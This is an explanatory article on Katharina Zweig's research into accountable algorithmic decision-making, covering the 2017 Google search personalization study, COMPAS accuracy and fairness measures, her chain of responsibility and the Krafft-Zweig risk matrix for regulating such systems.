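# Katharina Zweig's work on accountable algorithms and her risk matrix for regulating them

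## Zweig's research program and the systems it examines

Katharina Anna Zweig is a German computer scientist who studies software that scores people or sorts them into classes, such as programs that rate loan applicants or estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. She heads the Algorithm Accountability Lab at RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau, a university in southwestern Germany. Her work on regulation is based on two tools. The chain of responsibility lists the steps at which such software can go wrong and the people responsible for each, and the risk matrix is used to determine how much oversight a system needs. Both grew out of her earlier interest in what people can learn about the world from a computed number.

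### From network analysis to accountability

Zweig completed a diploma in biochemistry at the University of Tübingen in 2001 and another in bioinformatics in 2006. She began a doctorate on complex networks in 2003. These networks consist of nodes and links, and researchers use them to model friendships between people or interactions between proteins in a cell. Analysts often want to know which nodes are the most important. On the website of the Algorithm Accountability Lab, Zweig recalls that the field had about 60 measures of importance, and that she wanted to know why there were so many.

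She found an answer in an article by the network researcher Steve Borgatti, who argued that analysts should consider the processes that run on a network as well as its fixed structure. Friends pass on news, infect one another with flu and help one another out, and each of these flows needs its own measure of importance. Someone who hears all the gossip early may not be the person whose vaccination would slow an epidemic. Zweig concluded that nobody can interpret such a measure without knowing the social process behind it. In her book *Network Analysis Literacy* (2016), she worked out more generally when a given method supports a conclusion about the real world.

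The same problem arises when a court or a bank relies on a number that a program has computed about a person. In 2017 Zweig renamed her Graph Theory and Complex Network Analysis Group the Algorithm Accountability Lab. The lab's aims, listed on its *Research* page, include explaining existing decision systems to lawyers, journalists and the public, and working out when such systems are necessary. Zweig had already designed a degree course in socioinformatics, accredited in 2013, in which students learn to assess the social consequences of software.

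In 2016 she co-founded AlgorithmWatch, an organization that informs the public about the power of algorithms, with the philosopher Lorena Jaume-Palasí and the journalists Lorenz Matzat and Matthias Spielkamp. According to TU Kaiserslautern's press release *Cebit 2017* (2017), she wanted experts similar to auditors to check programs' code and award an official seal to those that passed, following a proposal by the Austrian jurist Viktor Mayer-Schönberger. Two years later she no longer favored such scrutiny for every system, because it would take far more effort than it was worth.

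From 2018 to 2020 Zweig sat on the inquiry commission that advised the German parliament on artificial intelligence. At its opening session the parliament's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, predicted that AI would write poetry, reward and punish. In her lecture slides *Fragen und Lösungen zur ethischen Digitalisierung*, Zweig (2019) condensed this into two fears, that machines will write poetry (*dichten*) and that they will judge (*richten*). Her research on accountability concerns the second fear.

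The Volkswagen Foundation funded a project on decision systems that Zweig led with the psychologist Anja Achtziger between 2018 and 2023. They chose criminal justice because errors there are grave and because, as the Algorithm Accountability Lab explains, it allows a comparison between people deciding alone, machines deciding alone and people deciding with a machine's help. According to the *Team* page of their current project, Trademas, they are now examining whether methods of "explainable AI", which are supposed to show why a system produced a given result, achieve what people expect of them. Zweig also writes for a general audience. Her latest book, *Weiß die KI, dass sie nichts weiß?* (2025), deals with the uses and errors of chatbots and AI agents. AlgorithmWatch still reports on the older kind of system. In August 2026 it published an article on the Dutch police, who kept crime-prediction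 software for a decade without evidence that it worked.

### What an ADM system is

The fullest definition of an algorithmic decision-making (ADM) system comes from *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (Krafft and Zweig 2019), a study that Zweig and Tobias Krafft, a researcher in her lab, wrote for the federation of German consumer organizations. An ADM system takes in information about people and their behavior and uses an algorithm, a precisely defined procedure, to turn it into a single number. That number is the decision, whether a human or the software then acts on it. By this definition, a chatbot becomes part of an ADM system when an employer uses it to grade job applications from 1 to 10, but a chatbot that drafts a letter is not an ADM system.

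Krafft and Zweig use the term "scoring" for systems that rank people by a number that can in principle be different for each person, such as the creditworthiness score of Schufa, a German credit bureau. A system classifies people if its designers have fixed the possible results in advance, as when an insurer assigns a driver to one of 39 no-claims classes. In practice, an institution can easily turn scores into classes. For example, a bank that refuses everyone below a certain score sorts its applicants into two classes.

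The rules that produce the number can come from people or from data. In an expert system, specialists write the rules, for instance as a decision tree, a sequence of questions in which each answer determines the next. A learning system derives its rules from records of earlier cases. Krafft and Zweig insist on distinguishing two algorithms in such a system. The learning algorithm searches the records for characteristics that go together with the outcome and stores what it finds in a statistical model. The decision algorithm then applies the model to a new person. It is usually simple, and someone who read only its code would learn little about why one applicant succeeds and another fails. Krafft and Zweig argue that, in most cases, the learning algorithm and the rules it has found are what need checking.

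Learning of this kind usually requires a ground truth, the recorded outcomes with which the algorithm can compare its guesses. For a bank, this is the record of whether each borrower repaid their loan. Developers also need a quality measure, a number they use to judge how well the system decides and whether they can stop training it.

An invented example shows that the choice of measure can change which decision rule looks best. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 loans, of which 900 customers repaid and 100 did not. A rule that approves everyone is right in 900 cases, or 90%. A stricter rule refuses 150 people, of whom 70 would have defaulted and 80 would have repaid. It is right about those 70 and the 820 reliable customers it approves, or 89%. Approving everyone therefore gives the higher share of correct predictions. But if each default costs the bank 5,000 euros and each reliable customer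 it refuses costs it 500 euros in lost profit, approving everyone costs 500,000 euros and the stricter rule only 190,000. A consumer advocate who counts reliable people refused a loan would again prefer approving everyone, since the stricter rule refuses 80 of them.

The data can't show which of these measures is right. In the 2017 release from TU Kaiserslautern, Zweig described the choice as one between approving few loans, which hardly ever fail, and approving more so that more people get the opportunities a loan brings. The ground truth also rests on the assumption that a customer's past behavior, or that of similar customers, predicts what the customer will do next.

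### Testing a system from outside

Operators rarely let outsiders see their training data or models, but outsiders can still test a system through black-box analysis. They feed it inputs, record the outputs and draw conclusions from how the two relate. Software engineers had long used this method, and Krafft and Zweig credit Nicholas Diakopoulos, then a journalism professor at the University of Maryland, with proposing in 2014 that the public should use it to examine decision systems.

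Slides from the Algorithm Accountability Lab (2018) show the simplest version, which is to vary one setting, keep the rest constant, and see how the result changes. This procedure fails for personalized systems because some of the settings belong to the user. A researcher who queries a search engine herself learns only what it shows her. Automated queries do not help much either, because their results may not resemble those of real users with browsing histories, as a researcher writing for the Berlin internet institute HIIG pointed out.

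Zweig's group got around the difficulty before the German federal election of September 2017 by asking real users for their search results. The background was the "filter bubble" theory, which the activist Eli Pariser put forward in 2011 after two of his friends searched Google for "Egypt" and received very different pages. Pariser feared that personalization would leave each person in a separate world of information. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018), in *What did you see?*, knew of no study that had measured this on a large group of users, though one journalist had compared the results of five people.

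Six of Germany's state media authorities commissioned the project, AlgorithmWatch was a partner, and the news site Spiegel Online helped recruit volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser plug-in, whose source code the team published. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the plug-in searched Google and Google News for the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians and sent the first page of results to a central server. People installed it 4,384 times, but the analysis covers only 1,705 users for Google's ordinary search and 1,550 for Google News, with more than half a million result lists in total. The team had to discard data from an early Firefox version because it gave all its users the same identification number, and it also removed faulty lists and lists with mostly foreign-language results.

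In their main test, Krafft and colleagues counted the links shared by each pair of donors who had searched for the same name at the same time. They subtracted the average number of shared links from the average length of a list and called the remainder the scope for personalization. This is an upper limit, because two lists can differ for many other reasons. For politicians, two donors shared an average of between 7.2 and 8.1 of about nine links, which left one or two. On Google News, they shared 17 or 18 of 20.

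Results varied more between users in searches for parties, partly because Google often showed people the website of a party's local branch. The team therefore repeated the count without links whose addresses clearly named a place.

| Search term | Average list length | Links two donors shared | Links not shared | Not shared, without regional links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
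| SPD | 9.0 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| FDP | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| CDU | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Die Linke | 8.0 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| AfD | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CSU | 9.0 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

After the correction, personalization could explain fewer than two links for five of the seven parties. The correction made almost no difference for the AfD, which had hardly any local websites in the results, or for the CSU, a Bavarian party, because few of the donors were in Bavaria.

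Averages can hide small groups, and about one pair of donors in ten shared only two links for the AfD. So the team also looked for result lists that resembled hardly any others. Many came from users whom Google had apparently assigned another language. A donor near Paris who searched for "AfD" got the French development agency along with the German party, and a search for "CSU" returned Colorado State University. The researchers could produce much the same lists by changing the language setting in a Google account. In the cases they inspected by hand, the unusual links led to sources such as *The Guardian*, *Le Figaro* and Wikipedia rather than to a different political view of the candidates. They concluded that Google's algorithm was not creating isolated filter bubbles.

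The evidence supports that conclusion well for these 16 names in these five weeks, but much less well beyond them. The donors were volunteers, many of them presumably readers of Spiegel Online, and may have been more alike than Google's users in general. Krafft and colleagues concede this but doubt it matters much, because donors in several countries who received English results also had very similar lists. That comparison covers about two dozen lists for one name at one moment.

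The choice of search terms probably matters more. A politician's name has obvious results, such as a personal website, a Wikipedia entry and social media accounts. The lists differed more when such pages were missing. Only 9% of pairs received the same set of links for Alexander Gauland of the AfD, who had no social media accounts, compared with 45% for the Green politician Katrin Göring-Eckardt. A search on immigration or taxes has no such obvious results and might have left more room for personalization. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019), a separate experiment on Google, noted that researchers still did not agree on whether filter bubbles exist.

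The design also could not show why two lists differed. Donors varied in location, language, login status and browsing history, so the team could not change one setting and hold the rest constant. It never found out, for example, why Google showed news stories above the results to only some of the users who made the same search at the same time. Counting shared links also cannot reveal a slant that is the same in everyone's results. The researchers tried to test for one by comparing how often Google displayed a news site with how many people visited it, but many of those visits start on Google, so the comparison is partly circular.

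The study did not cover social networks, where the fear of filter bubbles was greatest. Facebook offered no interface through which users could donate the political posts in their feeds without also exposing private messages. Krafft and colleagues asked for such interfaces and proposed that oversight happen in stages. A company could keep its code to itself as long as outside tests found little personalization. If the tests found a lot, and the groups of users turned out to be isolated from one another, investigators would then examine the content each group receives.

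## How to find where a decision system goes wrong

Testing a system from outside can show that it gives bad results without showing which decision in its development caused them. Zweig set out a method for tracing the cause in *Wo Maschinen irren können* ("Where machines can err"), a 2018 study written with Sarah Fischer and Konrad Lischka for the Bertelsmann Foundation. She explained the method to general readers in *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl* (2019), published in English as *Awkward Intelligence* (2022).

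The book begins with a filter, the *Algoskop*, which Zweig uses to pick out systems that decide about people, resources that affect them, or their chances of taking part in society. A program that removes faulty screws from a conveyor belt needs no special scrutiny, but one that chooses medical treatments does. Zweig examines each remaining system along a "long chain of responsibilities", from the first data to the final decision. The chain is so long, and so many people share the work, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible afterwards. Only two of the steps require technical knowledge, and she wants employees, consumers and citizens to have a say in every step. A practical way to assign responsibility is to ask at each step who made the decision and who could have made it differently.

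Zweig's main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. The company Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it in the late 1990s. COMPAS computes its scores from a 137-item questionnaire, using a formula that the company keeps secret. Outsiders could still test COMPAS after the news organization ProPublica published the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, along with records of who had reoffended.

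### Data

A system may learn from people who differ from those it will later assess. In their 2019 study for the consumer organizations, Krafft and Zweig give the example of a speech test by the Canadian company Winterlight Labs, which is meant to detect Alzheimer's disease and other neurological illnesses early. The company trained its software on native English speakers with a particular dialect. Those with Alzheimer's had trouble finding words, so the software learned to associate short pauses with the disease. People less familiar with English or the dialect also paused, and the software wrongly classified them as ill. Krafft and Zweig, who rely on a press report, say the problem came to light only after the company published its first results in 2016.

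The developers could have found this error only by comparing error rates between groups, including groups missing from the training data. Testing the software on more people like those in the original data would not have revealed it. The people who selected the data are responsible for the gap, and so is a clinic that uses the test on patients for whom nobody has checked it.

Crime data have another weakness, according to a handout from the Algorithm Accountability Lab. A system that learns from data on convicted criminals misses offenders the police never caught and includes innocent people convicted by mistake. Its ground truth therefore reflects what the authorities did as well as what offenders did.

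The choice of characteristics can also be unfair, even if the data are correct. COMPAS asks whether a person's parents or siblings have broken the law and whether the parents separated early. Zweig objects that people are not responsible for these circumstances and cannot change them. She contrasts this with car insurance, where new drivers of the same age start in the same class and then move up or down according to their own driving.

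### What to measure and how to learn it

Developers have to translate an aim such as "a good decision" into something a computer can measure, which Zweig calls operationalization. They also need a model of the problem, which determines what information the computer receives. Zweig's OMA principle is that the results can follow the moral standard people have chosen only if the operationalization, the model and the algorithm fit together.

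She illustrates this with software that assigns children to schools so that their journeys are short. "Short" could mean a low average or a maximum for every child. Suppose one plan gives three children journeys of 5, 5 and 50 minutes, while another gives each of them 25 minutes. An algorithm that minimizes the average picks the first plan. The calculation is correct, but the result is wrong if the city wanted to spare every child a long trip. The model can also be wrong, for instance if it uses ideal travel times or leaves out the walk to the bus stop. Such errors typically show up when a system passes its own tests but the people affected still find its decisions unreasonable. The authority that ordered the system is responsible for stating the aim, and the developers are responsible for translating it faithfully.

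The learning method then determines which people the system treats as similar. The lab's handout explains this with two invented hormones, "Sanftosan" and "Kriminolin", whose levels in the blood supposedly show who will become a criminal. Readers see the values of convicted criminals and innocent citizens as points on a chart and draw a straight line that separates the groups as well as possible, much as a method called a support vector machine does. At least three different lines make four errors, the fewest possible. Readers then judge an invented Ms. Müller from her two hormone levels, and the verdict can depend on which of these lines they drew.

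The lines also change if one kind of error counts for more. The English jurist William Blackstone would rather have let ten guilty people go than punish one innocent person. The handout contrasts him with former US vice president Dick Cheney, who held roughly the opposite view, and asks whether readers would change their view if the system were looking for terrorists. Developers can train a system in several ways and check whose classification changes to see how much the results depend on their method. How to weigh the errors is a moral question, and technical skill gives developers no special authority to answer it.

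### How COMPAS can be 70% right and mostly wrong

Northpointe advertised COMPAS with a quality of about 70%. In her book Zweig describes this as the share of correct decisions, but the figure measures something else. As Krafft and Zweig (2018), in *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann*, explain, the company used a measure called the ROC AUC, or AUC for short. To compute it, one forms every possible pair of a person who reoffended and a person who did not:

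AUC = pairs in which the reoffender has the higher score ÷ all such pairs

Random scores would give about 50%. The measure makes sense when someone has to choose between two people, such as two job applicants. Judges, however, consider each defendant separately and decide whether that person's risk is high enough to justify a harsher decision.

For judges, Krafft and Zweig prefer the PPV<sub>k</sub>, a form of the positive predictive value. If k people in the data reoffended, one takes the k people with the highest scores:

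PPV<sub>k</sub> = reoffenders among the k highest scores ÷ k

The two measures can differ widely when few people reoffend. Krafft and Zweig describe a group of 30 people, 10 of whom reoffend. This gives 200 pairs, and a system that orders 140 of them correctly has an AUC of 70%. In their example, 5 of the 10 people with the highest scores reoffend. They then take 100 people, 10 of whom reoffend, and arrange them so that the AUC is again 70%. Now only 2 of the 10 people with the highest scores reoffend. The AUC stays at 70% because the 90 people who do not reoffend create many easy pairs near the bottom of the ranking, which make up for the errors at the top.

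In his master's thesis, *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikatoren im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation*, Krafft (2017) calculated how far apart the two measures can be. In the extreme case, a system with an AUC of 0.75 could have no reoffenders among the k people it scores highest. He then applied both measures to the Broward County data. COMPAS sorts people into ten risk classes, and the company describes classes 8 to 10 as high risk.

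| | Any new offense | New violent offense |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 11,777 | 12,526 |
| Reoffended within two years | 4,262 (36.2%) | 1,085 (8.7%) |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Reoffenders among the k highest scores | 2,260 of 4,262 (53.0%) | 220 of 1,085 (20.3%) |
| Reoffenders in classes 8 to 10 | 57.8% | 17.8% |

About 80% of the people with the highest scores for violence therefore had no recorded violent offense in the following two years. The figure is 82% for the company's own high-risk classes. Zweig's book gives somewhat better results for COMPAS, perhaps because it refers to a narrower group. About 25% of the people in the highest risk category reoffended violently, and just over 70% committed any new offense.

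She also writes that guesses based on the general rate of reoffending would have been only slightly worse. Krafft's figures do not support this for violent crime. A person chosen at random had an 8.7% chance of reoffending violently, while a person with one of the highest scores had a 20.3% chance, more than twice as high. So the scores contain information, but far too little to justify treating people with the highest scores as likely to commit violence.

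Krafft urges caution about the data, which cover one program in one county. He could not tell exactly how the sheriff's office defined reoffending or whether everyone had been free for the full two years. If some people were in prison for part of that time, they had less chance to commit another crime, and the scores may look worse than they are.

The share of correct decisions can also mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people will reoffend. A tool flags 250 people, of whom 50 reoffend, so it is wrong about 200, or 80% of those it flags. It misses the other 50 reoffenders and correctly leaves 700 people unflagged. With the 50 reoffenders it finds, that makes 750 correct decisions, or 75%. A rule that flags nobody would be right about 900 people, or 90%, but would find no reoffenders. A court needs the 80% figure to decide how much weight to give a warning, and whoever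 buys the system has to ask for it.

### When two ideas of fairness conflict

Measures of quality count errors across everyone, while measures of fairness compare groups. ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly placed African Americans in the high-risk class far more often than white people, and called the system racist. The company replied that the same score should mean the same thing for everyone, and COMPAS was fair by this standard. For example, if 60% of the people in class 8 reoffend, the rate should be 60% for both African Americans and white people, and for both men and women.

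Both sides could be right about the numbers. In *Fairness und Qualität algorithmischer Entscheidungen*, Zweig and Krafft (2018) draw on a proof by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that the two standards generally conflict when one group reoffends more often than the other. They explain this conflict with two imaginary groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 105 | 135 |
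| Reoffend | 45 (43%) | 45 (33%) |
| Placed in the high-risk class | 36 | 24 |
| Reoffenders in the high-risk class | 30 (83%) | 20 (83%) |
| Reoffenders in the low-risk class | 15 of 69 (22%) | 25 of 111 (23%) |
| Wrongly placed in the high-risk class | 6 | 4 |

Zweig and Krafft start with everyone in the low-risk class. They then move people to the high-risk class in batches of five reoffenders and one person who will not reoffend, until about 22% of those left in the low-risk class are reoffenders. Group A starts with a higher rate, so it needs six batches, while Group B needs four. Each class now has about the same reoffending rate in both groups, as the company demands. But Group A makes up 60% of the people wrongly classed as high-risk and only 44% of the population. Among people who will not reoffend, 6 in 60 (10%) are classed as high-risk in Group A, compared with 4 in 90 (about 4%)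 in Group B.

Software that makes fewer mistakes can reduce the conflict, but the conflict disappears only if the predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend equally often. Zweig and Krafft leave aside why the reoffending rates differ. The reason matters because the rates come from official records. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behavior, a system could meet the company's standard perfectly according to those records and still overstate that group's risk.

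Zweig and Krafft conclude that society has to choose between such standards and should not leave the choice to a small team of computer scientists. They want the people affected, or organizations that represent them, to take part when the possible harm is serious. They also see a conflict between standards as a sign that the situation may be too complex for an ADM system. They weaken this argument by acknowledging that human experts face the same contradiction and that nobody had noticed it until researchers tried to build fairness into software. They also suggest using several systems built by different teams, so that no single idea of fairness prevails.

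Others have tried to combine the standards. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses the Broward County data to calculate two measures of accuracy and one of fairness for COMPAS and combines them into an overall rating. The rating depends on how much weight each measure receives. Someone still has to choose those weights, but this approach makes the choice explicit.

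### Interpretation, use and feedback

The number that a system produces still needs interpreting. The company behind COMPAS is responsible for its "high risk" label, but a court that uses the label is responsible for finding out what it means. The label compares a person with a reference group of 7,381 people, whom the company ranked by score and divided into ten equal classes. Classes 8 to 10 count as high risk, so they contain 30% of that group by design, however many of its members went on to commit violence. Suppose a court deals with a similar group in which 8.7% will reoffend violently, as in Broward County. Even if the program ranked everyone perfectly, at least 71% of the people in the high-risk classes would not commit a violent offense. A judge who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably do it" would therefore still be wrong, however much the ranking improved.

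People can also mistake a statistic about a class for a fact about one of its members. If half of the people in a class reoffended, the system assigns a 50% risk to everyone it later places in that class. Zweig compares this to how insurers charge new drivers based on the accidents of similar drivers. Krafft adds that people tend to consider software predictions more reliable and objective than other information, which makes them harder for a judge to disregard.

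The purpose of the system matters just as much. Some American states use such predictions after prisoners are released, to give scarce therapy places to those with the highest risk, while others use them in court before sentencing. A warning that is wrong four times out of five might be good enough for offering therapy, where a mistake wastes a place in a program, but it is a poor reason to keep someone in prison. Zweig and Krafft also point to the training of the employees who enter the data and of the people who make the final decision. The institution that trains these people and sets the rules for using the system is responsible for errors at this step.

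A decision system may learn from what happens after its decisions, but it often gets data on only some of its mistakes. A bank finds out when a borrower fails to repay, but it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Zweig and Krafft call this asymmetric feedback and wrote in 2018 that its effect on learning systems was still unclear. Social networks have an easier task, since users show with every click which posts they want to see. In criminal justice, a wrong prediction may cause the outcome it predicted. Krafft warns that someone whom a court wrongly punishes as dangerous might become a criminal as a result, and the records would then appear to confirm the prediction. Operators can look for such effects only if they track what happens to people after the decision.

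### Are human judges any better?

People make serious mistakes too, and Zweig takes this defense of the software seriously. In her slides *Ethics and Accountability of Algorithmic Decision Making Systems* (2019), she asks whether humans are the best option for judging other humans, and cites a study in which judges became less willing to release prisoners early the longer it had been since their last break. In *Entseelte Entscheidungen* (2018), slides for a trade union, she mentions a German experiment in which applicants with German-sounding names got 14% more job interview invitations than applicants with Turkish-sounding names.

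Krafft's thesis also describes an older case. In 1966 New York State had to release Johnnie Baxstrom and 967 other offenders for legal reasons, although the authorities considered them dangerous. Four years later, only 14.2% had committed another offense, and about 2.5% a serious violent one. On these figures, the authorities' judgment was wrong more often than the COMPAS scores for violence. The comparison is rough, since the two groups lived decades apart and researchers followed them for different lengths of time.

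Zweig and Krafft answer that human and machine prejudices work differently. At its best, a person's prejudice is a first impression that can change as they examine the case more closely. A finished program applies the same rules to everyone, and arguing with it doesn't change them. Zweig also notes in her book that, according to other researchers, people without legal training predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, and she adds that someone who guesses at least knows it is a guess.

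The answer is a convincing warning against trusting a score too much, but it does not show that judges decide better without one. A rigid rule also has an advantage, because fatigue before lunch does not affect it and outsiders can measure its errors, as Krafft did. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare judges working alone with judges who use the software on similar cases.

### Chatbots as decision systems

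The chain of responsibility also helps with chatbots, the subject of Zweig's 2025 book. But when an employer uses one to grade job applications, different people are responsible for different steps. The company that trained the language model chose the data and the learning method, probably without this use in mind. The employer decides what a good grade means and what happens to applicants with a bad one. If the employer has no record of how earlier applicants performed, it has no ground truth to check the grades against. A well-written explanation from the chatbot is no substitute, because it cannot show how often such grades are right.

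## How to place a system in the risk matrix and what each class requires

Checking every step in the chain of responsibility takes time and money, and few people would want to spend either on software that recommends shirts. In their January 2019 report for the consumer federation vzbv, Krafft and Zweig therefore proposed a risk matrix for deciding how much scrutiny a system needs. One axis shows how much damage the system could do, and the other how hard it is for the people it is used to assess to get a second assessment. The riskiest systems lie in the corner where both values are high. Krafft and Zweig divide the matrix into five bands, regulatory classes 0 to 4, and the operator's duties increase with each class.

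### Estimating damage potential

The first step is to estimate the harm that wrong decisions could do:

damage potential = harm to all individuals judged + any harm to society beyond that sum

Inaccurate credit scores harm both individuals and society. A reliable customer whose score is too low may be unable to build a house. If scores are generally too high, banks lose money and eventually stop lending. If they are generally too low, people can't get loans and miss economic opportunities. In other cases, such as false news on social networks, most of the harm is to society. One person can scroll past a false story in seconds, but false stories that reach millions of people could damage trust in a government or in democracy.

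Krafft and Zweig propose estimating both parts with a socioinformatic analysis, which examines a system together with the people and institutions around it. The analyst first identifies everyone who could suffer, cause, increase or reduce the damage, including the people the system judges, the employees who used to make the decision and the institution that profits from the system. The analyst then considers how they might react. A bank employee who takes the blame for every bad loan may turn down slightly risky customers, and might approve more of them if software shared the responsibility. Applicants may try to manipulate their scores once they know the rules, so full disclosure can also do damage.

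Krafft and Zweig illustrate the analysis with airline seat allocation. They cite a survey by the British Civil Aviation Authority, in which 35% of Ryanair customers who would not pay extra to sit together were separated from their group, compared with a general average of 18%. This is a nuisance for each passenger, but it can also affect others in an evacuation. The Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body, studied evacuations and found that separated family members try to reach one another, sometimes against the flow toward the exits, which can delay everyone. Krafft and Zweig therefore want permanent monitoring of the seating software. The case is a good argument for looking beyond the individual passenger. However, the size of the damage depends on how often evacuations happen and how much time the passengers lose, and Krafft and Zweig estimate neither.

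The same software can also be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A program that recommends clothes does little damage when it is wrong, but a similar program could advertise untested treatments to vulnerable patients. The risk can change even when the data and the recommendations stay the same. On YouTube, adults can stop a video that starts automatically, but a toddler whose parents have left the room cannot. The writer James Bridle suspected that some channels made senseless children's videos purely so that autoplay would pick them up. Krafft and Zweig therefore classify particular uses of a program and reject one-off technical approval of the program itself.

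### Estimating dependence

In 2019 Krafft and Zweig called the second axis the possibility of re-evaluation. A customer who gets poor recommendations from one online shop can go to another, so dependence is low. It is higher if one provider dominates the market, but a right to object can reduce it. Some German states check income tax returns automatically. Taxpayers cannot choose a different tax office, but they can file an objection and have a human official look at the case.

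*How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* (Krafft, Zweig and König, 2020) redefined this axis as the scope for "agency loss". The term comes from agency theory, which studies what happens when a person, the principal, relies on an agent who knows more and may have different aims. Agency loss is the difference between what the agent does and what the principal can legitimately expect. Here the principal is the person the system assesses, even if they never asked to be assessed. The agent is the system and the people who commission, build and run it.

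Krafft and colleagues name four things that increase the scope for agency loss:

- People cannot easily switch to another system. Dependence is especially high when the state uses a system and nobody can opt out.
- They cannot tell from the results whether the system serves their interests.
- The system is complex enough to learn rules that nobody foresaw.
- It decides automatically, without a human to review the result.

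Suppose ten employers use ten different programs to select job applicants. By the 2019 definition, an applicant's dependence is fairly low, because if one program rejects her she can get a second assessment elsewhere. But she cannot tell from a rejection whether the program put women at a disadvantage, and all ten may do so. The 2020 definition takes this into account.

The damage axis also changed. In 2019 it covered harm from wrong decisions in general. Krafft and colleagues point out that human decision-makers also make mistakes, and they count only harm that results from agency loss, such as harm from errors a better system would have avoided.

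The broader definition has the drawback of combining a person's lack of alternatives with the complexity of the software, which need different remedies. An appeals procedure helps a person without alternatives, while unpredictable software needs technical tests. A high position on the axis does not show which of these remedies is missing.

Others also regard dependence as important. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020) adopted the matrix in a report on AI ethics and named its axes the intensity of potential harm and the dependence of those affected on the decision. In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas (2025) makes a similar argument from philosophy, that people can be at risk simply because they depend on someone else's decisions about an AI system, if the decision-maker fails in their responsibilities toward them.

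### The duties in each class

The duties are of two kinds. Transparency requires the operator to disclose information, and traceability requires that an overseer be able to check it. An operator can provide transparency by naming its data sources, but an overseer needs the data to verify that statement. Krafft and Zweig give the example of French tax software whose code the authorities published in 2017. The code had about 1,000 functions and 17,000 variables and was written in a language its developers had created, called "m". The authorities did not publish the compiler needed to run the code, so researchers could not test it until hackathon participants wrote one.

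Each class includes all the duties of the classes below it.

| Class | Additional duties | Example from 2019 | Example from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None in advance; overseers investigate if they suspect harm | Personalized advertising for clothes | A service that sends customers clothes to suit their taste |
| 1 | Disclose the quality measure, the result and the learning method; explain who makes the final decision; allow black-box analysis | Google's search engine, as long as it personalizes little | Advertisements in a search engine |
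| 2 | Disclose the training and input data; let overseers recalculate the system's quality | Personalized job advertisements | Software that selects job applicants |
| 3 | Give overseers the training data and access to the learning process; use explainable methods | Personalized election advertising | Detection of breast cancer in scans |
| 4 | Do not use a learning system | A score that China was expected to give every citizen | Weapons that kill without human oversight, as a disputed case |

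An investigation in class 0 might begin with a suspicion that a shop advertises more expensive goods to one group than to another. An overseer would compare the average prices and test whether the difference could be due to chance. If the shop does treat the groups differently, its system may move up to class 1. Krafft and Zweig see no need for operators to register systems in class 0 but would consider registration from class 3 upward, whereas the German Informatics Society wanted operators to register every ADM system.

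As a rule of thumb, they put any system used in a decision process that is subject to legal requirements in at least class 1, regardless of where it falls on either axis. They then checked how far Google already met the class 1 duties. The company had published more than 150 pages of instructions for the people who rate its search results, but it kept the ratings secret, revealed little about its learning method and offered no interface for researchers.

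Job advertising belongs in class 2 because a platform could illegally hide certain jobs from older people. An overseer who knows which characteristics the system uses can look for age or gender, and for data that reveal them, such as drugstore orders, which often indicate a customer's gender. Krafft and Zweig found no published information about the data or the quality measure that the German job platform Stepstone used, so Stepstone did not meet the class 2 duties.

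In class 3, the overseer should be able to repeat the training. This requires the original data and the settings the developers chose beforehand, such as the number of layers in a neural network. Alternatively, the operator can hand over the program code, including the part that trained the model. Krafft and Zweig put election advertising in class 3 because German broadcasting rules give parties equal access to airtime, and software that favored one party could distort an election without anyone noticing. In the cancer example, a missed tumor can be fatal and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary mastectomy.

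In 2019, Krafft and Zweig's ban on Class 4 systems allowed an exception if the operator could prove that the overall benefit was large enough. Krafft and colleagues described the class differently in 2020, as covering uses that affect fundamental values and involve trade-offs a society will not accept, even with safeguards.

### A worked case: car insurance that watches the driver

Telematics insurance shows how a system can change class while its code stays the same. The insurer records how a customer drives, and an ADM system uses the data to set the premium. In 2019 customers could still choose an ordinary policy. Krafft and Zweig saw possible harm to individuals, depending on their income, but no further harm to society. But they considered occasional investigations insufficient and wanted insurers to provide an interface for permanent checks on discrimination, which corresponds to class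 1.

Now suppose that every insurer requires telematics. Some invented figures illustrate the effect on the first axis. If 100,000 customers have such a policy and the system wrongly charges 5% of them an extra 200 euros a year, the total harm is 1 million euros a year. If 40 million drivers have to take part, at the same error rate, the total is 400 million euros. Each wrongly judged driver still loses 200 euros, but some can't afford it and may have to give up their cars. Society may also be harmed, for instance if people with low incomes can no longer get to work.

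The second axis depends on how the insurers organize the scoring. If each company develops its own system, a driver with a bad score can try another company. If they all buy the score from one provider, the driver can get a second assessment only by appealing. On the 2019 criteria, competing scores and a good appeals procedure might keep compulsory telematics in class 2, while a single score without appeal would put it in class 3 or 4. Krafft and Zweig write in a footnote that a change in the market would drastically alter their assessment and could even justify a ban.

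However, a second score does little to help a driver who objects to the surveillance itself, because the next insurer also wants to record every trip. Krafft and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that a system may be unacceptable because it relies on far-reaching surveillance, but they treated this as a separate regulatory question. Someone who wants to ban compulsory telematics for that reason would need an argument from outside the matrix.

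### Can people agree on a class?

Neither version contains numerical thresholds, and Krafft and Zweig concede that different people may place the same system differently. They write that the Chinese government would see much less damage potential in a citizen score than a democracy would. Their own placements also changed. In 2019 they put election advertising in class 3, but the 2020 article lists political microtargeting, which shows different advertisements to different voters, under class 4 as a practice that might deserve a ban.

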